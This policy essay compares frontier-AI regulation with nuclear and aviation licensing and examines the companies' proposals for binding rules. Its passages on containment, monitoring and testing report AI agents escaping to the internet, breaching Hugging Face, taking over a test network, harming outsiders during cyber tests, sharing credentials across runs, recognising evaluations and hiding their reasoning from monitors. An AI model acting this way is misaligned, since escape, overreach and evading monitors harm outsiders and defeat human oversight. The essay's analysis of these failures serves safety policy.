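California and New York passed narrower laws than their legislators first proposed. Industry pressure and reasonable caution would each produce that result, and we can't tell from public records which mattered more. The EU did act, so its case needs less explaining. Its power over testing is uncertain, which seems to be because a slow legislature wrote the rules for an earlier generation of AI.

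The evidence is thinnest for Britain. As technology secretary, Peter Kyle described loss of control over AI as catastrophic, so ignorance can't explain inaction at the top of government, whatever backbenchers knew. None of the seven explanations fits African governments well. They have no frontier developers to regulate, and they hope AI will bring growth.

It is harder to determine why all these governments have failed to control training and internal use. If either the evidence dilemma or Wiener's account is right, we would expect rules about hacking and very few about superintelligence. The two explanations differ in what they would lead us to expect when good evidence of a new danger appears before any disaster. METR's November finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is evidence of that kind. So far the clearest response in Congress is Lori Trahan's draft, which would require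 disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. If Congress passed those requirements before any accident, that would be evidence against Wiener's account.

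## Nuclear and aviation licensing: what proving safety in advance takes

In Europe and the United States, a company can train and deploy a frontier model without first getting government approval. For a nuclear reactor or an airliner, the company must first convince a regulator that the design is safe enough. Amodei wants AI rules modelled on aviation's, and some researchers would go further and make developers prove safety before training. Nuclear and aviation engineers can offer such proof because they know a great deal about how their machines fail, while AI developers know much less about their models.

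### How reactors and airliners get permission

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both to build a reactor and to run it, and can apply for the two together. The NRC's rule *Burden of proof* normally requires the applicant to prove its case in commission proceedings, so inconclusive evidence counts against the applicant. By contrast, a model would stay in use if the evidence for blocking it under the FRONTIER Act were inconclusive.

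The NRC's safety goal is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks people face. Engineers can't measure that directly, so they estimate the frequency of two events that would come earlier in an accident. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) gives a guideline of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. These figures apply to operators who want to change an existing licence, and the NRC treats them as indicative.

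Engineers have to calculate the risk that a reactor's core will melt, because no one can run a reactor for 10,000 years to measure it. They list everything that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, a fire or an earthquake. They then work out which safety systems would also have to fail, and multiply the probabilities. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both generators fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. But if one generator failure in ten has a cause that stops both generators, such as contaminated fuel, the plant loses all power about once in 10,000 years.

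The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima was a shared cause of this kind. It knocked out backup power for several reactors, and three cores melted. Counting Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, commercial reactors have had at least five meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one every 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is worse than the NRC's guideline, although most of those reactors were never subject to it.

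The NRC knows that its risk models are incomplete. For example, it can't explicitly calculate how much a badly run organisation adds to the risk. So it also expects several physical barriers between the fuel and the public, backup systems that don't all fail for the same reason, and monitoring after a change. The NRC also uses risk assessment to oversee reactors once they are running.

Aircraft makers have a similar burden. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a type of aircraft after the maker has shown that the design complies with the rules. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets stricter targets for failures with worse consequences.

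| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Discomfort, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

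The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough arithmetic that British regulators began while certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They assumed that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted such faults to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Later they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion flight hours.

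Meeting the probability target isn't enough. As a rule, no single fault may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. The FAA doesn't think anyone can usefully estimate the probability of pilots' errors. For complex software, it also looks at how carefully the maker specified, built and checked the software. The FAA sets no probability target for some emergency evacuation equipment, because too many things can lead to an evacuation. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead.

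Boeing's 737 MAX shows how this system can fail. Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly if the aircraft's new flight-control software malfunctioned, so it rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic and let the software rely on one sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress later told the FAA to focus more on how applicants document failures and pilots' response times.

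### What an AI developer would have to prove

A safety case is the developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough for one use in one setting. A case for a chatbot would not cover the same model once a company gives it administrator rights on its servers.

*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator set the acceptable level of risk and that developers have to show they stay below it. The evidence would cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument a developer could use. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or that other trustworthy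 AI systems vouch for it.

The first argument, that a model lacks dangerous skills, is the simplest, but it is getting harder to make as models improve. OpenAI can't make it about GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills, for example, because the company itself rated them "Critical".

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants governments to set "red lines" for AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems won't cross these lines. OpenAI's agents crossed one when they broke into computers at Hugging Face.

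In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, much as physicists checked before the first atomic test in 1945 whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. One of those physicists, Arthur Compton, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. By her 1959 account, the calculated figure was slightly below that. Tegmark and his students had already tried a version of this calculation for AI in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which uses games to estimate how often a weaker AI can successfully oversee a stronger one. With a large gap in ability, the overseer succeeded between about 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game. These games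 are very different from real oversight, so the results don't estimate the real risk, but they do show how far the field is from a calculation like Compton's.

A regulator would have to choose a target for AI, and it couldn't start from an accident record, as the British did, because AI has caused no catastrophes. It could borrow the NRC's goal of keeping the risk below 0.1% of the risk of dying in other accidents. Accidents kill very roughly 1 in 2,000 Americans a year, so an AI system that might kill everyone would need a yearly probability of doing so below 1 in 2 million. Many people would want a stricter limit for extinction. The security practitioners surveyed in 2026 gave a median estimate of 33% for AI operating outside human control within ten years, or about 4% a year. That is tens of thousands of times the limit, though the estimate is an opinion and losing control need not kill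 anyone.

The regulator would also have to decide whether to measure failures per task or per day. A limit of 1 failure in 10,000 tasks would still allow 100 failures a day from a model that handles a million tasks a day.

At present developers mostly rely on judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on the blog thezvi, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on the dangers of a new model and then goes by "vibes", without making clear what result would have triggered stricter precautions. It also says that most of the resulting decisions are good. But an outside regulator can't check such a judgement the way it can check a calculation.

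Part-by-part analysis is the hardest step to apply to AI. Engineers know what a pump is for and how pumps fail, but nobody can examine a frontier model's billions of learned parameters and identify which ones would lead to a dangerous act.

The organisation around a model is easier to analyse than the model itself. Researchers at Oxford and the group SaferAI applied three safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a generic AI developer, constructed from public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026), they found a named role that could approve a model's temporary use before an audit was complete, but none that could withdraw it. OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, but its reviews arrived about 30 minutes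 late. Human reviewers of AI-written code tended to accept the agent's account of what it had done. A licensing inspector could find problems like these, and order the company to fix them, without understanding the model.

A licence would have to cover testing too. An aircraft maker can keep its first flights away from towns, but AI agents under test have already affected outsiders. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, compared the Hugging Face breach to a new aeroplane falling out of the sky on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

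### How many clean tests it would take

If nobody can analyse the model's parts, a developer could try testing the whole model many times. Suppose the model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the developer needs enough clean trials that a model with failure rate p would have had only a 5% chance of passing them all:

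(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical developer that runs 1,000 one-hour trials at once.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 125 days |
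| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | About 340 years |

A large developer could afford 30,000 trials, but government testers have run far fewer. Britain's AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 43 runs in its July 2026 cyber tests. Even if all of them had been clean, AISI could have ruled out only failure rates above about 7%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine runs, or about one in five, and affected real people and organisations. That is far above 1 in 10,000, though AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive, so it isn't the rate for a released product.

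One failure raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000. If the developer retrains the model to fix the fault, the count strictly speaking starts again, because the retrained model is a different model.

The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. When AISI measures how often models cheat in its evaluations, it treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. A monitor that caught only half the failures would double the number of trials needed with no detected failures, to 60,000.

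Keeping trials independent is a bigger problem. A developer that needs 30,000 trials might write 300 scenarios and run each one 100 times. If the model does much the same thing each time it faces a scenario, the evidence is worth little more than 300 trials, which gives a bound of 1%. Unlike generators, agents can also link trials by communicating between them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a run in which an agent publicly posted its own account credentials so that agents in other runs could use them, and later left them written instructions on how to coordinate.

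Tests also differ from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible environment. The company's researchers have tried to narrow the gap by taking real, anonymised conversations with an older model and having a new model write the next reply. They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations and four models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed significantly between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. For one of the models, the researchers finalised their predictions before they could see any data from real use.

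This is good evidence about common failures but much weaker evidence about rare and disastrous ones. Even 1.3 million conversations with one model without a failure would rule out only failures more common than about 1 in 430,000, assuming that future users behaved like past ones. Old conversations are also a poor guide to what a model will do with tools or abilities that its predecessor lacked.

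### Models that notice the test

Unlike a reactor, a model might behave more safely because it is being watched. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure comes from AISI's pre-release testing, so it isn't a rate for ordinary use. It also doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested, much less that it behaved differently as a result.

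Other methods give different numbers because they measure different things. When OpenAI's researchers directly asked a model whether it was in a test, it recognised standard safety tests 98.9 to 100% of the time. Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in the internal workings of Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

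Models that suspect they are being tested may behave better or worse than they would in real use. OpenAI found that models that reasoned a lot about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. In AISI's July incident, an agent wrote that the code-sharing site it was using was probably real, but still treated the site's real developers as part of the exercise. It might have behaved better if it had never suspected a test. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the tests are useful for comparing models.

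For a licence, though, the worst case matters most. If a model behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and suspected one in 96% of trials, only 1,200 of its 30,000 clean trials would be evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the stakes are real. The upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions would be 1 in 400, and the developer would need 750,000 clean trials to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. If the model suspected a test every time, no number of trials would be enough. AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but test results alone can't rule it out.

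### Evidence that doesn't depend on good behaviour

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the activity inside it. If their methods worked well enough, an inspector could check whether a model was planning to deceive without relying on its output. Anthropic's audit shows that developers already use such methods in safety assessments. But nobody has established how often the methods miss a dangerous intention, and a safety case with a numerical target needs that error rate.

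A simpler method, reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, is becoming less reliable. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese account of AISI's findings. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

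Limiting what a system can reach is the part of a safety case closest to nuclear practice, since a containment building works whatever goes wrong in the core. It's also the easiest part to check, because inspectors can attack the barrier without the model's cooperation. Containment had a poor record in 2026. OpenAI's agents twice got out to the internet, and two models took over AISI's hardened test network in every completed run. Some of the failures came from ordinary mistakes that a competent inspector could have caught. But a containment case gets weaker as models improve, and a company that wants to sell a model eventually has to release it from containment.

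Mathematical proof offers the strongest guarantee, but only for a narrow claim. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that the core of a small operating system called seL4 does exactly what its specification requires. A developer could use proven software to contain a model, and AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis should make such proofs much easier to produce. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Russell, Tegmark, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the approach to AI systems. The method needs a mathematical description of what counts as harm and a model of how the AI's actions affect the world, and nobody has either for a general-purpose agent.

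None of this makes the case that a frontier model is safe to the standard required of a nuclear reactor. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) argues that we urgently need better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI. AISI says developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended.

### Whether a licence nobody can get is a ban

A rule that required reactor-grade proof today would therefore stop frontier development, even without an explicit ban. Critics of licensing can point to nuclear power, where only two reactors became operational under the old process in nearly 40 years, according to *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* from the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation. High construction costs and cheap gas also held reactors back. Still, licensing gives regulators a reason to refuse, because people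 blame them for a meltdown but rarely for deaths from the pollution of a coal plant that a reactor would have replaced. An AI regulator would have the same incentive, because the public would never see the medicines that a refused model might have helped to find.

A standard that nobody can meet also raises a democratic objection, because it leaves the decision to prohibit superintelligence to officials and hides that decision in technical language. If legislators want a prohibition, they should vote on one, as the bills to ban superintelligence would have them do.

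People who doubt that superintelligence is dangerous can also object that a harmless machine would be refused a licence. Even if the true probability of catastrophe were one in a billion, the developer couldn't prove it, because the methods for doing so don't exist. A demand for a precise figure might also produce a made-up one. The NRC's risk models rest on decades of data about pumps, valves and earthquakes, and even so the NRC won't decide on the numbers alone.

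Supporters of licensing reply that this is how it should work. If an airline said its engineers didn't know how to calculate the risk of a crash, nobody would accept that as a reason to let it carry passengers. The people exposed to the risk haven't agreed to it, and the company is the only party that can pay for the research to reduce it. As long as a company can release a model without a safety case, it has little commercial reason to learn how to make one. Unlike a ban, a licensing rule would also let a company end the prohibition by presenting good evidence, without waiting for a new law, but only if the regulator says beforehand what evidence would be enough.

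Whether a licensing rule would amount to a ban depends on the system. For a model with modest abilities, a developer can argue today that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, so the rule wouldn't block it. For a frontier model that only a company's own staff use, the company might be able to base a safety case on strong containment, though the record of 2026 suggests that several companies would have failed at first. Neither argument would work for a superintelligence on general release, which could cause a catastrophe almost by definition and would be better than its makers at finding holes in their barriers. A licensing rule would amount to a ban on such a system until the science improved, and it seems reasonable to ask for proof before anyone builds it. The objection that licensing amounts to a ban is much stronger against a rule that holds every current frontier model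 to a nuclear reactor's numerical safety standards.

The nuclear regulator is moving towards more flexible licensing. In March it announced Part 53, a new route that it says will make licensing advanced reactors faster and cheaper (NRC, 2026). Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, then show that the design meets them, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) by the law firm K&L Gates. This approach would suit AI, because nobody yet knows the right measure of risk. But the regulator needs enough expertise to reject a bad proposal, and the safety team at the EU's AI Office has only 38 people.

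Until someone can calculate the risk from frontier models, a regulator could treat them as the FAA treats evacuation equipment and require specific features instead of a risk estimate. The failures of 2026 suggest several: a training run that halts automatically when an agent leaves its permitted environment, a named person with the power to withdraw a model from internal use, and a barrier that outside experts have tried and failed to break. A developer could meet all of these requirements today, but doing so would not prove that a superintelligence was safe. A licence based on them should therefore state which abilities it covers and lapse when a model exceeds those abilities.

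## The AI companies' own proposals for binding rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked Congress to make safety rules for frontier models compulsory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most detailed proposal on 30 November 2026. It would let the government stop a company from training a model or using it internally, a power that no government clearly has today. But in October Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill with a much narrower power to block, so some critics doubt the company will fight for the stronger version.

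### What the companies asked for between June and September

In June Anthropic published a framework for a federal law that would let the government block risky models. Developers would have to test their models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). They would also have to release a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

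OpenAI published its own blueprint the same month, proposing to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, so that it could evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement. In a marked-up copy of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the obligations are presented as a list, when they have to be met in order and depend on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state. For example, an evaluator can't fail a model until someone has decided what counts as failing.

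On 9 September OpenAI said voluntary commitments were no longer enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do and limited to the handful of companies at the frontier. He also wanted developers to tell an outside organisation promptly if a model broke into its systems during development or testing. That duty would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned, but he endorsed no federal bill by name and didn't say which authority could stop a developer.

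Amodei's call for slower development, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), followed three days later. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. He thinks they can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He still rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

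### The five principles

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a federal law with five elements. The table lists them alongside Anthropic's voluntary measures. It draws mainly on Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) and the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
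| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally; disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes redacted risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or outsiders they license; a government power to block release, training and internal use | Works with METR, Britain's AISI and CAISI |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for outside assessors | Has begun to host them |
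| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days at first before a much more capable model may help improve its successors | Waits 14 days, as a trial |
| Capability thresholds | A power to block models that pass a threshold without matching safety standards | Has delayed its next model's pre-training by at least six weeks |

The law would cover only frontier companies. States could go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei would pair the rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China, so that slower American development didn't give China the lead.

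Starting risk assessments at training would close the largest gap in present laws, but it wouldn't ensure that the assessments are good. The blogger thezvi finds developers' existing risk reports useful and often embarrassing to the companies, but doesn't see how to write a requirement that would prevent companies from complying with empty paperwork. thezvi notes that Anthropic already keeps one framework for California's SB 53 and another for its own decisions.

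The power to block would apply when a model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", which gives officials far more discretion than a fixed number of deaths would. Amodei would limit that discretion with a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. The fifth principle would also give officials firmer criteria in the form of thresholds. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability to caps on computing power and would let a qualified agency such as CAISI set them, but he doesn't propose specific levels. To stop a training run at such a threshold, the agency would also have to test the model during training.

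Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think this kind of review is bound to fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a given model will be. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Safety is hard to prove in advance, which supports their objection, at least for the second and fifth principles. A regulator that approved a model on weak evidence could leave the public worse off than one that admitted it didn't know. But the objection doesn't apply to the waiting period, which would hold back every much more capable model whether or not anyone had found a danger in it. It also applies less to embedded evaluators, who can check whether a company is following its own procedures without predicting what a model will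 do.

### What an embedded evaluator could see

Amodei takes the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its employees. An auditor who visits once a year sees finished models and prepared documents. Embedded evaluators would also examine how a company trains its models, report incidents and check that it keeps its promises. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes evaluators who would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and who could publish their findings with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

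The rest of Amodei's plan depends heavily on them. A company could easily break a waiting period in secret, since only people inside it can see which model is used for which research. If the law allows safety research during the wait, someone also has to judge whether a project described as safety work is really making the next model more capable.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to accept evaluators on similar terms. According to thezvi, neither company has fully delivered, because giving evaluators real employee-like access exposes trade secrets and is expensive and annoying. The same concern led Anthropic to redact parts of METR's study. A law could help by making evaluators liable for leaks, as bank supervisors are, and by letting someone other than the company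 decide what to redact.

### How a waiting period slows the loop

If each AI model speeds up work on the next, the gaps between generations shrink, and people have less time to study each model. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the waiting period to a "control rod" in a reactor.

The figures here are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the first new generation of models takes six months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before:

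6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

However many generations the company builds, all of them together take less than a year. Now suppose that after each generation the company must stop for 90 days, or about three months. The total time for n generations becomes:

12 × (1 − 1/2^n) + 3n months

Ten generations then take about three and a half years. The building time still shrinks towards zero, but the waits don't, so the company can never complete more than about four generations a year.

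| Waiting period | Time for ten generations | Highest possible pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Just under 12 months | No limit |
| 14 days | About 17 months | 26 generations a year |
| 60 days | About 32 months | 6 generations a year |
| 90 days | About 42 months | 4 generations a year |

Amodei's proposal would keep only the new model out of work on the next generation during the wait. People and older models could continue that work. The calculation assumes that all of it stops, which changes the result a great deal.

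Suppose they do continue, at the speed of the best model that has finished its wait. The first generation is ready after six months. During its wait, people using older tools finish half of the second generation, and the first model completes the other half in six weeks. The second generation arrives after ten and a half months and the third after thirteen and a half. By month 18 the fourth generation has finished its wait and can build a new generation every 11 days. The company reaches its tenth generation after about 19 months, so under these assumptions the 90-day wait adds only about seven months to the original year, and progress still accelerates.

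This supports a complaint by Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI. He told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast", and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is probably right about a fixed 90-day wait, but his claim is too strong for the plan as a whole. An agency could extend the wait substantially, as Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports, and could block a model under the fifth principle. Whether it would do either depends on thresholds that don't exist yet. Congress could also slow progress by forbidding a company to train another much more capable model until the last one had finished its wait.

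Other assumptions in the illustration may overstate the danger. In it, the tenth generation takes about nine hours, but pre-training a frontier model now takes weeks or months, and experiments need chips as well as ideas. If those limits hold, the loop could never run that fast, and the main benefit of a wait would be time to study each model. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a 90-day wait would leave just enough time for similar work on a new model, but 60 days would be too short.

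A company might also avoid the wait altogether. The wait would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could split one large advance into several small ones, none significant by itself. A sensible rule would compare each model with the last one that had finished its wait, so that the small advances would be counted together.

### What Anthropic does without a law

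Anthropic itself waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, it can still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe, Mynavi News reports. Amodei admits that two weeks is far less than he wants the law to require, but says it still stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Two weeks would also leave outside evaluators very little time.

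Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and will postpone it again if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, no incident prompted the delay, and the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, but smaller research projects continue.

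Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, a company acting alone won't wait 90 days. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, and one of its managers said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A law would impose the same wait on every American developer, so none would fall behind the others by complying. Anthropic presents its voluntary measures as experiments and can end them at any time.

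### The draft bill of October

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching a confidential draft bill to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could stop a company from releasing or using a model only if they faced a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

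Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess each developer periodically. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. If the evaluators found such a risk, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, which could be long after they first noticed it. The department, but no other federal body or official, could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

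| | October draft | November essay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground for blocking | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, from three causes | Unacceptable risk to the public, or safety standards that lag behind capability |
| Who decides | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, under a defined administrative process |
| Outside assessors | Periodic evaluations | Licensed testers, and evaluators embedded in the company |
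| State laws | Overrides some rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that the three causes leave out harms such as AI-powered fraud. The threshold is indeed high. The Hugging Face breach fits two of the three causes but did far too little damage to meet it.

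However, the FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures and also gives only the Commerce Department the power to block. The more important difference is that the House bill lets the commerce secretary suspend a model first and justify the order afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the department to persuade a judge first.

Anthropic had reason to want court review. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that export controls in June kept two of the company's models offline until 1 July, and that officials made the decision in hurried phone calls with the company. Court review would protect developers from such hurried decisions, and judges can issue emergency orders quickly. But the department would have to prove an imminent catastrophe with evidence that comes largely from the company.

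An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft represented the June framework and contained "sensible policies". That is hard to reconcile with the framework's position on state law. In June the company wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate if there was no strong federal law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and that a federal law should override state rules only if it was at least as strict. The draft lets the government act only with a judge's order and only against an imminent catastrophe, so it isn't obviously strong. But it does create a power to stop a model, which California's law lacks.

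### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published a different plan by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They argue that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. At each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going further. The test at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

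OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is a single number that shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of a word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Developers can track this number from one model to the next. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's published figures also come from predicting its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

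The plan relies on shared standards among developers and gives government no specific role. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit is, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Lehane had written in September that industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules, so the plan doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI has changed its mind about legislation. Companies that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and Amodei wants the government to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

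OpenAI gives a good reason for common standards. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether its rivals were taking similar care, and the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei draws a different conclusion from the same problem, arguing that compliance has to be compulsory because one company that defects can endanger everyone.

### Who gains from the rules

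Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern. But a company can believe in a danger and still prefer the remedy that hurts it least, so sincere concern doesn't rule out regulatory capture.

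Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules suited to companies with many lawyers let incumbents write the law and keep new competitors out. The exemption for smaller companies partly addresses this, since a start-up would face no duties until it neared the frontier, when it would already be spending enormous sums. The waiting period would also hurt the leader most, because companies that are behind could keep working while the leader's best model went unused. Anthropic has the highest-scoring public model, so the waiting period would be a poor way for Amodei to hold back his rivals. Heavy testing and licensing costs would suit an incumbent better, so that part of his plan deserves the most scrutiny.

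*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from the conservative site Hot Air, makes a different charge, that the outside evaluators belong to a network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic and to effective altruism, so a law that relied on them would put Anthropic's friends in charge of its competitors. Such ties are common because the safety field is small, and they don't show that Anthropic controls the evaluators. METR, for one, publicly reported how much of its evidence the company had removed. But rivals could fairly complain if one small circle did all the testing, and a public agency that licensed, assigned and paid the evaluators would address much of that complaint.

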